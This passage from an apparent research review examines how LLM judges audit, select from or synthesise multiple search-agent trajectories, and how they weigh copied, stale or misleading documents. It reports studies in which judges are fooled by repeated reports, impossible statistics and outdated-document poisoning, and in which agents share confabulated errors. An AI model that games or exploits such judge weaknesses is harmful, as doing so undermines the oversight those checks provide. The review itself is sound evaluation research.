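Research has no written procedure of this kind, and auditing it is much harder. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed search trajectories and had annotators label where and why each one went wrong. They distinguish six causes, including gaps in search coverage. The most common, at 27%, is poor handling of candidate answers. Existing auditing methods, run with the frontier model GPT-5.5, located the critical step in at most 52% of cases, allowing some tolerance. The best of them identified the step, named the right cause and proposed an adequate repair in 26.6% of cases. Liang and colleagues' method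 raised this to 32.3%.

Those auditors knew that the search had failed, which a judge comparing two agents doesn't know. But they had no second trajectory to compare it with and did not know the right answer, so these figures aren't estimates of how often a judge would miss a thin search.

### Does more research deserve more trust?

If the judge gave the extra lookup too little credit, a simple fix would be to favour the agent that did more research. Lee and colleagues tested the opposite rule by running eight agents on each question and taking the answer from the one that made the fewest tool calls (searches and page visits). The table compares a single agent's average score with the score under this rule.

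| Benchmark | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 27.4 → 41.3 | 40.3 → 56.0 | 50.2 → 67.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 49.1 → 62.0 | 58.7 → 70.7 | 64.2 → 74.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.0 → 27.1 | 39.4 → 41.3 | 45.7 → 46.5 |
| DeepSearchQA | 32.4 → 33.3 | 49.3 → 54.7 | 54.4 → 56.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard (long answers to medical questions) | 8.7 → 8.9 | 12.9 → 12.8 | 9.7 → 5.3 |
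| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 37.5 → 35.2 | 40.5 → 39.6 | 40.0 → 38.4 |

Choosing the shortest search raised the score in all 12 comparisons on the first four benchmarks, most of all on BrowseComp, though some of the gains are small enough to be noise. On the two benchmarks that require long answers, it lowered the score in five of six comparisons, with the largest drop for MiniMax-M2.5 on HealthBench-Hard.

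A likely explanation for the BrowseComp result is that an agent stops when it finds a convincing answer and keeps searching when it doesn't. The difficulty of the question can't explain the result, because the rule compares eight attempts at the same question. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged about 70 tool calls out of a maximum of 100. Around 15% of Qwen3.5-122B's runs exceeded the limit on how much text the model could hold, and another 15% used up their tool calls. An agent that reaches either limit gets one last chance to answer, so a very long search often ends in a guess.

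Lee and colleagues also let Qwen3.5-122B clear old material from its context and continue. A single agent then scored 46.5% on BrowseComp, and choosing the shortest of eight searches scored 55.3%. The gain was 8.8 points, compared with 15.8 without clearing, as one would expect if part of the original gain came from avoiding agents that had run out of context space.

In the same experiment, the published figures for choosing the agent with fewer calls are identical to those for choosing the more confident agent, with both two agents and four. That looks like a copying error. The two-agent results would imply that when only one agent was right, it was the one with fewer calls about 86% of the time, but this figure isn't reliable.

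Long answers are different because no single fact ends the search, and another source can add a point that the graders reward. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged only 7.6 tool calls on HealthBench-Hard, so the shortest of eight attempts may have involved almost no research. The drop from 9.7 to 5.3 should be interpreted with some caution, since it rests on 100 questions and the other two models barely changed.

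Across different questions, a long search is also a sign that the question is hard. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), an agent's accuracy was 81.3% on tasks where it made only a few tool calls and 17.5% on tasks where it made more than 40. It was 66.7% on the few tasks where it made none. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about software. Success fell as searches got longer, but the very shortest searches also did badly because many had stalled before doing any real work. An agent may be right to keep searching on a hard question even though its chance of success is low.

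Some long searches also cover very little. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) describes agents that find a wrong candidate early and spend most of their searches on it, without considering alternatives. An agent could run fifty searches about the wrong architect and still not learn where Ida Brekke was born. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that unsuccessful runs generally used more computation than successful ones, often because the agent tried to make sense of unhelpful results. The paper stresses that the link between computation and failure is only a correlation.

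Agents can also stop too soon. *ET-Agent* (2026) added a hint to the end of incorrect trajectories to make the agent continue, and the agent could then correct a considerable number of its answers. More research helps in such cases, as with Jim Cummings.

A judge told to reward thorough research might also reward steps that add nothing. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes testing this by padding a correct trajectory with repeated steps and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version, but reports no results for this test. Long trajectories are harder to judge anyway. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), judges choosing between pairs of tool-using trajectories performed much worse on long ones.

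### What the judge should compare

Instead of counting searches, a judge could compare what the agents found and where they looked:

1. Find any observation in either trajectory that would settle the question, and check that it concerns the right subject.
2. Check whether the agent with the other answer also saw it. If not, check whether that agent looked anywhere it was likely to appear.
3. If neither agent has such an observation, ask whether the sources they searched are complete enough for silence to count as evidence.

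In the El Dorado case, the less-informed agent missed the key observation, the line about Cortés. Its failure to find evidence is therefore not evidence against "supports", and the judge only has to decide what "stars" means. For *Civilization IV*, there is no such observation and no complete source, so the verdict remains "not enough information". In the lighthouse example, the sentence about Gothenburg answers the question, and Agent A never searched for a birthplace.

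Wu and Cardie didn't test instructions like these. The best support for them is indirect. Fox and colleagues' judges did better when they listed facts before checking for them, and Mohammadi's did better with explicit steps to check.

A judge can also apply the second step too rigidly. In an example from *EVIDENT* (2026), an agent had to find out whether any storm warnings were active for Oklahoma City. It used the weather site's search box and correctly answered that there were none. Two of the three judge models rejected the answer because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page, while the human annotator accepted it. An agent can check for warnings by more than one route, as long as the route it takes would have turned up a warning if there had been one.

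If both agents looked in the wrong places, the judge can't find the missing evidence by comparing their trajectories. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends that the judge search for that evidence itself before deciding. Finding it for the claim about Jim Cummings would have taken one more lookup.

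## Can the judge find the right answer when neither agent has it?

A judge can find the right answer when neither agent has it, but in Wu and Cardie's tests it rarely did. The table shows how often their judge succeeded.

| How the agents failed | FEVER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Different wrong answers, or no answers | 5 of 34 (15%) | 10 of 143 (7%) |
| The same wrong answer | 1 of 88 (1%) | 0 of 115 (0%) |

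The judge's instructions partly explain its low success rates when the agents give different wrong answers. Wu and Cardie describe the judge as free to replace any pair of flawed answers, but its prompt allows this only when neither agent gave a usable answer. When the agents give two different answers, the judge has to select one, so it will be wrong if both are. Wu and Cardie count these pairs together with blank ones, so it isn't clear how often the judge was allowed to replace both answers.

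FEVER has only three labels, so if two agents give different labels and both are wrong, the remaining label must be right. A judge that knew both agents were wrong could answer every such question correctly without reading any evidence, but the judge isn't told this. It picked the right label 15% of the time, whereas picking a label at random would succeed a third of the time. The sample is small, but the whole 95% interval (6–30%) is below one third. This is what one would expect from a judge that usually picks one of the agents' answers.

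### Two rescued answers

In one of the FEVER successes, the claim was that the television series *Flaked* "was renewed for a seven episode season". One agent found no mention of a renewal and answered "refutes". The other agent's reasoning was incomplete. The judge correctly chose "not enough information".

Wu and Cardie consider this an impressive recovery, but one of the judge's four FEVER rules covers this exact situation by suggesting "not enough information" whenever an agent answers "refutes" for lack of evidence. The judge also didn't have to discover anything about *Flaked*, since "not enough information" is the only label that needs no supporting fact.

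The HotpotQA example is more interesting because the judge had no list of labels to choose from. The question required finding the actor who appears in all eight *American Pie* films, and then his co-star in *Armed and Dangerous*. Both agents found the actor, Eugene Levy, but not the co-star. One stalled there, while the other tried to look up *Armed and Dangerous*. The judge correctly answered John Candy.

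Wu and Cardie attribute this to the agents' partial work combined with the judge's own knowledge. Levy's name was in the trajectories, and Candy's apparently came from the judge's training. The answer is correct but not fully supported, since nothing the agents retrieved links Candy to the film. Without knowledge of the film, the judge would have had to guess, because it can't leave the answer blank. A reader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the judge recalled it or guessed.

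### Why shared errors are harder

When two agents disagree, each trajectory gives the judge a reason to question the other, but a shared error removes that reason. Suppose both lighthouse agents read "a Norwegian architect", stop there and answer Norway. A careful judge might notice that neither agent looked for a birthplace. But Gothenburg appears in neither trajectory, so the judge has nothing to replace Norway with unless it remembers the answer or searches for it. If both agents had instead retrieved the sentence about Gothenburg and misread it, the judge could correct them from the record.

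The agents are also usually right when they agree. On FEVER, they gave the same answer on 371 questions and were right on about 283 (76%). A judge with no other information should therefore accept a shared answer.

On hard questions, two agents that agree can be more likely to be wrong than right. To explain why majority voting can fail, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question that an agent answers correctly 20% of the time, while it gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and another 30%. With enough attempts, the vote always settles on the most common wrong answer, even though some of the attempts are right. Two independent attempts would agree 38% of the time, and in about nine out of ten of those cases they would agree on a wrong answer. This can happen without the agents influencing each other if they are prone to the same mistake.

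*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* calls it "confabulation consensus" when agents with similar training reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. The similar reasoning can look like independent confirmation. In a medical example from *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges several reasoning traces into one graph, six traces contained the wrong diagnosis for a birth defect, omphalocele, but the conclusion had the correct one, gastroschisis. The repetition made the wrong step look reliable, and a reader had to notice that it contradicted the conclusion.

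*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found that agents sometimes chose the same answer on the basis of incompatible clinical arguments. A judge that read the arguments could see that at least one of them was wrong, a useful clue it would miss if it saw only the answers. The shared answer might still be right.

There is also evidence that judges can overturn a unanimous answer. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a model that read the agents' complete reasoning recovered correct answers even when all the agents agreed on a wrong one, and its helpful corrections consistently outnumbered its harmful ones. The paper attributes these recoveries to combining correct intermediate steps from different traces.

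This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wu and Cardie's result. A judge can find a faulty step and redo it when the question contains everything needed to solve the problem, but if the agents never retrieved a key fact, the judge can't reconstruct it from their reasoning. Wu and Cardie's judge was also a much older model, and its prompt had no instructions for cases where both agents give the same answer and it looks wrong.

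### Would more varied agents help?

Wu and Cardie don't explain why their two agents differed. Both were the same model, apparently with the same prompt, and ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word piece. In principle they should have produced identical trajectories, but they gave different or missing answers on 129 of the 500 FEVER questions and 196 of the 500 HotpotQA questions.

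The likely cause is that hosted models aren't perfectly repeatable even at temperature 0. Tiny differences in a server's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and a different search term early on can lead to different pages. If so, the agents disagreed by chance and still had the same weaknesses. When both were wrong on HotpotQA, they gave the same wrong answer 45% of the time, even though the questions are open-ended.

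Wu and Cardie also tried three, four and five agents at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's choices more random. The exact-match score fell as low as 36.6% on HotpotQA, from 42.2% with two agents, and to 70.6% on FEVER, from 74.0%. These lower scores are barely above those of a single agent with no judge. The score rose only on MuSiQue, from 36.0% to 38.4%. Wu and Cardie conclude that too much variety can add noise and that two agents offer the best balance.

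The experiment doesn't establish this, because the number of agents and the temperature changed together. The higher temperature could have made each search worse, and the experiment didn't include a two-agent run at 0.7 to check this. Lee and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of 1.0 and found that more agents helped. With GLM-4.7-Flash as both agent and judge, the average score across six benchmarks was 39.0 with two agents, 42.6 with four and 47.9 with eight.

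More agents make the judge's choice harder. For long web searches, Zhou and colleagues report how often at least one attempt was right and how often their trained selector returned a right answer. The last column divides the second figure by the first and includes easy questions on which every attempt was right.

| Attempts | At least one right | Selector right | Selector's success when a right answer was available |
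|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 94% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 71.5% | 89% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 75.3% | 87% |
| 16 | 90.9% | 78.6% | 86% |

When the number of attempts rose from two to 16, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt rose by about 19 percentage points, and the share for which the selector chose a correct final answer rose by about 11.

Training can also make an agent's attempts more alike. Zhou and colleagues compared the passages that different attempts retrieved for the same question, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the average overlap was 0.36 before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and 0.87 after it. On a single attempt, the trained agent was right 43.7% of the time and the untrained one 24.9%. But across 64 attempts, the trained agent found the right answer at least once on only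 54.2% of questions, compared with 67.4% for the untrained one. A developer who picks the agent with the best single-attempt score may therefore leave the judge with fewer questions where any attempt has the right answer.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using a different model for each agent may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models, two at a time, on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the HELM tests, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. The models matched substantially more often than that, and two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

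Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size, and between more accurate models. Improving both agents may therefore reduce the total number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to spot by comparing their answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, though giving weaker models an equal vote probably contributed too.

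*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The choice of models still matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) took pairs of answers to hard science questions in which at least one answer was wrong, and measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer. The rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs of models. A developer could run a similar test on questions with known answers before choosing two agents.

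None of these studies of different models tested search agents. Searching could reduce shared errors if a source corrects a false belief that both agents hold, or cause new ones if both rely on the same misleading page.

Whichever models are used, it helps to have the agents answer before they read one another's work. *POIROT* (2026) had agents vote on which component had caused a system to fail. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they were unanimous more often in all nine configurations. In one system, sharing assessments turned about half of the cases from right to wrong and corrected none. The agents had converged on the most visible component instead of the one at fault, and a judge that received only the final votes would have seen a strong consensus.

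### Building an answer from several trajectories

Lee and colleagues designed their judge, AggAgent, to combine partial results. It works as follows:

1. The judge receives the question and some basic information about each trajectory, such as its length and how often the agent used each tool.
2. It retrieves the agents' final answers and looks for disagreements.
3. It searches individual trajectories for keywords. It can limit a search to observations, which prevents it from mistaking an agent's claim for something a source contained.
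4. When a match looks important, it reads up to five consecutive steps in full.
5. It checks the agents' claims, logic and arithmetic against the observations.
6. It writes an answer with an explanation that makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the trajectories.

The prompt tells the judge to treat observations as the ground truth and to "count evidence, not trajectories". One clear observation should outweigh several agents that reached a different answer by reasoning. If no trajectory is fully reliable, the judge should build an answer only from verified parts. This rule is stricter than Wu and Cardie's prompt. A judge following this rule could not have supplied John Candy's name from memory, but could have given it if one agent had identified Levy and another had retrieved the cast of *Armed and Dangerous*.

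The prompt is less strict about errors both agents make. It warns the judge that agreement alone isn't enough, but requires it to look up at least one key claim only when the trajectories disagree.

The table compares AggAgent with a judge that writes an answer after reading only the agents' final responses. Both had eight attempts per question, and the same model served as agent and judge. The search column averages four benchmarks with short answers or lists, and the reports column averages two that require long answers.

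| Model | Method | Search | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Single agent | 33.5 | 23.1 |
| | Judge with final responses | 50.7 | 26.3 |
| | AggAgent | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Single agent | 46.9 | 26.7 |
| | Judge with final responses | 62.1 | 34.2 |
| | AggAgent | 64.4 | 38.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Single agent | 53.6 | 24.8 |
| | Judge with final responses | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| | AggAgent | 68.5 | 34.9 |

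On the search benchmarks, most of the improvement over a single agent comes from having eight attempts and a judge of any kind. Access to the trajectories adds two to three points. On reports, it adds more than ten points for GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest model, but only two for MiniMax-M2.5.

Lee and colleagues also tested a version of AggAgent that had to select one trajectory and return its answer. Synthesis did better overall, by a large margin on reports and a smaller one on search tasks, where selection was sometimes competitive. Synthesis probably helps more with reports because two reports can each cover points that the other misses.

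Lee and colleagues report that AggAgent sometimes built a correct answer from trajectories that were all wrong. Judging from the scores, this seems uncommon for short answers. The clearest case is on BrowseComp-Plus, where MiniMax-M2.5 judged eight attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash. At least one attempt was right on 72.0% of the 150 questions, and AggAgent scored 72.7%, a difference of one question. The judge must therefore have answered at least one question correctly when all eight attempts were wrong, and possibly more if it also missed some that the agents had right. When GLM-4.7-Flash was the judge, AggAgent scored 71.3%, below the 72.0% of questions that at least one attempt got right.

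Synthesis can help more with long answers, because they can be partly right. On HealthBench-Hard, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 24.5 when AggAgent combined two attempts, whereas always picking the better one would have scored 21.3. With eight attempts, AggAgent scored 28.0, but always picking the best one would have scored 40.9. Combining two incomplete answers can therefore produce a better answer than either, but the best of eight is often better than what the judge writes.

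### A selector that writes nothing

Zhou and colleagues' selector also uses evidence from several trajectories, but it can only return an answer that an agent gave. It first turns the trajectories into a network, with a point for each search and each piece of retrieved text. It then links trajectories that retrieved the same passage or, in long web searches, visited the same document. Information passes along these links, so what one agent found can affect the score of another agent's answer. Finally, the selector scores each answer against its own trajectory and returns the highest-scoring one.

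Removing communication between trajectories lowered average accuracy more on long searches (from 78.6% to 72.7%) than on shorter ones (from 45.2% to 43.9%).

On the shorter searches, with 16 attempts per question by two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the selector scored 45.2% and 49.2%, while the best synthesising judge scored 43.9% and 48.0%. On long searches, the selector scored 78.6% and the best synthesising judge, which read summaries, scored 77.0%.

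These results favour selection less clearly than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues tested six versions of the agent on shorter searches, and a synthesising judge beat the selector on three of them, with a largest lead of 42.9% to 41.2%. The selector had also trained on over 100,000 questions with known answers, while the judges were general-purpose models not trained for the task. The tests on shorter searches used exact match, so a judge could lose points by rewording a correct answer.

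The type of question seems to matter too. With attempts from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the judge that read summaries scored 48.0% and the selector scored 44.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where answers require combining facts from several articles. On Natural Questions, where one passage is often enough, the selector scored higher, 47.4% to 41.2%. This fits the idea that synthesis helps when agents have found different parts of an answer. But with attempts from a version trained on successful searches, the two methods tied on 2WikiMultiHopQA, perhaps because more of the attempts were already complete.

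After Zhou and colleagues discarded the base model's unusable attempts, only 58.2% of questions had a right answer among the candidates, so the selector could score no higher than that. A judge that writes its own answer from the candidates could in theory get some of the remaining questions right, but the best one still scored lower overall than the selector, so any correct answers it added didn't make up for its other mistakes.

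### Choosing a method

For short factual questions, selection is a sensible default if at least one agent is likely to be right. It leaves a correct answer unchanged, and the answer's source is easy to trace. A trained selector also needs very little compute. Zhou and colleagues' selector took 0.27 GPU-hours to process 3,125 questions, compared with about 70 for AggAgent, although that figure includes restarts and waiting time. The difference matters less on long research tasks because the searches are so expensive. In Lee and colleagues' tests, AggAgent added only 5.7% to the cost of running eight agents.

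Combining the agents' findings suits reports and multi-step questions, where each agent may have found something the other lacks. The judge should look up anything it adds from memory or mark it as unsourced, so readers can tell which parts of the answer have a source.

Neither method helps much when the agents share an error because evidence is missing, so the judge needs to search. KARL, a 2026 system that Lee and colleagues describe, gives the agents' final answers back to the search agent, which still has its search tools and could find a page that none of the original attempts had opened. Lee and colleagues object that this can be expensive and that KARL ignores the full trajectories. A judge could search less by reading the trajectories first and looking up only what they lack. In the lighthouse example, the judge would search once for Ida Brekke's birthplace, even though both agents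 had answered Norway.

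## How does the judge weigh documents that contradict each other?

When documents contradict each other, many language models accept a claim more readily if it appears several times, even if the repetitions are copies of the same text. Some can identify which of two sources has the better track record but don't use that information when they answer. On RAMDocs, a 2025 test that combines several kinds of conflicting evidence, the best system in the original study used a 2024 model and got 34.4% of questions fully right.

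Lee and colleagues' judge treats observations as the ground truth. This guards against agents that invent facts, but a judge can still be wrong if it faithfully follows misleading pages. A page may be false or out of date, or several pages may copy the same mistaken article. A page can also be accurate but describe a different person or thing with the same name.

Before the judge compares dates from different pages, it has to work out whom each page is about, because pages about different people don't contradict each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Michael Jordan's birth year. An agent that reads about the basketball player answers 1963, and one that reads about the professor of the same name answers 1956. Both are right, so the judge should return both years and say whose they are, which a judge that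 can only pick one answer can't do. But if another page gives 1998 for the basketball player, it contradicts the first page, and the judge should reject 1998.

### Does the cited page support the claim?

Two agents may also disagree because one misreports its source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises how often this happens. On one benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another, which uses real requests to the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks score citations differently, so their results are hard to compare.

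A citation can link to a working page on the right topic and still not support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The textbook page covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. In the study, judges therefore score relevance and factual support separately.

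The instructions in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), on legal citations, make the same distinction. The judge must check that any quoted words appear on the cited pages, and that those pages support the specific claim rather than just cover the same area of law. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) goes further for medical claims. Its judge may use only the quotation as evidence, and has to decide whether a faulty claim overstates the quotation or adds something it doesn't mention.

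### Does repetition count as evidence?

If both pages do support their claims, the judge has to weigh them. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested what moves a model's answer when it reads a group of documents. Earlier work by Wan and colleagues in 2024 had compared one document on each side. Naphade built a larger dataset, GroupQA:

1. GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no questions on 95 topics, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory.
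2. Software turned each question into a positive and a negative statement and searched Google for both, taking the top ten results for each.
3. Two language models labelled each page as supporting yes, supporting no or neutral.
4. Software extracted the most relevant paragraph from each page, without its source or date. Naphade then dropped questions that had evidence for only one side.

This left 1,635 questions and 15,058 paragraphs, about nine per question. The main experiment used 200 of the questions. Models first answered from memory and then read up to ten documents that all opposed their answer. These were either different web documents or paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

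| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed answers 6 to 12 percentage points more often than different documents did, although paraphrases add no new evidence. When different documents did change an answer, it took 1.3 to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

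The comparison may exaggerate the effect of repetition because GroupQA has only four or five documents per side on average. Many questions probably ran out of different documents before reaching ten, while GPT-4o could keep producing paraphrases.

When two agents disagree, the judge's situation also differs because it sees evidence for both sides. When Naphade started with one document on each side, models changed their answers much less often, and repetition had less effect. In that setup, different documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, but paraphrases sometimes still influenced smaller models more.

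Order and prior belief mattered too. When one document supported each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document that agreed with it came first. (The order in which a judge sees the agents' answers is a separate matter.)

Larger models moved less from their original answers. Naphade's fitted trend across ten models implies an average shift of about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Naphade also reports a much larger difference, about tenfold, between Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, but this looks like a mistake. The two figures, 0.0074 and 0.075, nearly match the change in each model's average probability of answering yes, where shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

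The models were also poor at identifying which documents influenced their answers. Llama-3.1-70B was right on only 26% of questions when naming the document whose removal would change its answer most, compared with about 11% for a random pick. A judge's account of which source persuaded it is therefore weak evidence of that source's actual influence.

GroupQA has no answer key, so these results show what changes an answer, but not whether the change improves it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used false claims about invented people so that the judges couldn't rely on memory. Each judge read news reports that repeated a claim, then was asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

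| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report are no better evidence than one, so a judge that weighed them properly would give the same answer in the first two columns. The two small models' answers differed widely between those columns, and the note had no apparent effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. When shown the note, Gemini rejected every claim. It also rejected true claims, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one source.

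Copied articles are common in real news. In a sample of 200,000 articles, Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet, usually because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. An agent that cites articles from three newspapers may therefore have only one original source.

One remedy is to remove copies before the judge reads the evidence. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. But copies are hard to find. Ordinary text comparison missed every article that a language model had reworded. Checking whether an article contained new names and figures caught most of those, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had adapted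 from a shared source.

It is less clear whether models respond to repeated text or to the apparent number of sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts, one from a government agency and one from social media. Repeating the social-media table under the same username shifted the models' preferences by 30 points on average. Using a second username for the repeated table shifted them by 34 points, but listing both usernames above a single table shifted them by only 6. This suggests that the repeated text causes most of the shift.

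Metales and colleagues found the reverse for Llama 3.2, which accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. But the tasks differed. Schuster and colleagues asked models to choose between two versions of a fact, while Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true.

### Do models use what they know about a source?

When claims were not repeated, the models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals or social-media users. That is a reasonable default, but a judge also needs to use evidence about the particular source, not just its type.

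*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this with newer models. In each scenario, two sources give conflicting reports. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swap the two track records and leave everything else unchanged. They also vary whether the reports come from independent records, when the reported events happened, and the order of the text. The table shows how far each change moved the model's choices, in percentage points and ignoring direction.

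| Model | Identifies the better track record | Track record | Independence | Time of event | Order of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 |
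| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |

All seven models could identify the better source, but the effect on their choices ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. Zhang and colleagues don't count either choice as correct, but if two reports differ only in who made them, a judge that has to choose should follow the source with the better track record, as GPT-6 Sol did. GPT-6 Sol scored near zero for independence, but in a simpler comparison its choices moved by 42.3 points depending on whether two speakers relied on the same original record, so the low score doesn't mean that it ignores shared sources.

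Instructions can help a judge take a source's track record into account. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts in the prompt raised the effect of track record from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising those facts by source made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64.4 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to track record under any of these prompts.

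Signs of careful research can also mislead a judge. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked six models to estimate a figure, such as a company's customer retention, from a message thread in which four sources disagreed. One source described a plausible method and gave statistics that were either valid or impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When a single source disagreed with the others, impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

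When they reviewed the same claim on its own, all six models identified the impossible margin of error at least 95% of the time, though they usually missed a subtler flaw in a marketing example. In the thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the margin of error in 29% of cases and still endorsed the source in about half of those.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting models to check the statistics makes them more sceptical in general, because they also relied less on valid statistics. Claude Opus 4.5 did a little better. A checklist naming the exact flaws reduced the source's influence by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's figure outright. But nobody would have such a checklist in practice, since writing it requires knowing the flaws in advance.

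Another option is to rate the sources before answering. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested this on a question set about common misconceptions, and the score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### What if a document is out of date?

A reliable document can support the wrong answer if it is out of date. For four decades, the *Chevron* decision required US courts to defer to federal agencies, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 2024. Older legal guides may therefore accurately describe a rule that no longer applies.

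In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 changes in medicine, law, software and platform policy. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any documents, but got 74 of those wrong after reading one outdated document.

Dates alone did little to prevent this. The researchers gave models the same document and asked about a date either before or after the change, and their answers changed only slightly. When the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

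A judge therefore benefits from a record of which documents have replaced which, but it can rely on that record too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges saw summaries of both the old and new standards. For 24 answers that cited a replaced standard, the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that still listed the old standard as in force.

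| Judge | Errors caught from the summaries alone | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Replacing "in force" with the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help the judges catch the errors they had started missing. They treated a gap in the record as evidence that nothing had changed. The warning worked much better for the three stronger models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that were still valid, compared with none without the warning. With a complete record, the judges caught at least 47 of 48 errors, so records are still useful.

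### RAMDocs and MADAM-RAG

A real search can return documents with several of these problems at once. To test this, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions like the one about Michael Jordan. Each question has one to three correct answers, and one to three documents support each answer. The researchers also add zero to two false documents, made by replacing the correct answer in a real page with a plausible wrong one, and zero to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. A system gets credit only if it gives every correct answer and no false one.

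They also designed a method called MADAM-RAG, which works like this:

1. Each document goes to a separate agent, which answers the question from that document alone. These agents don't search, and all of them are copies of the same model.
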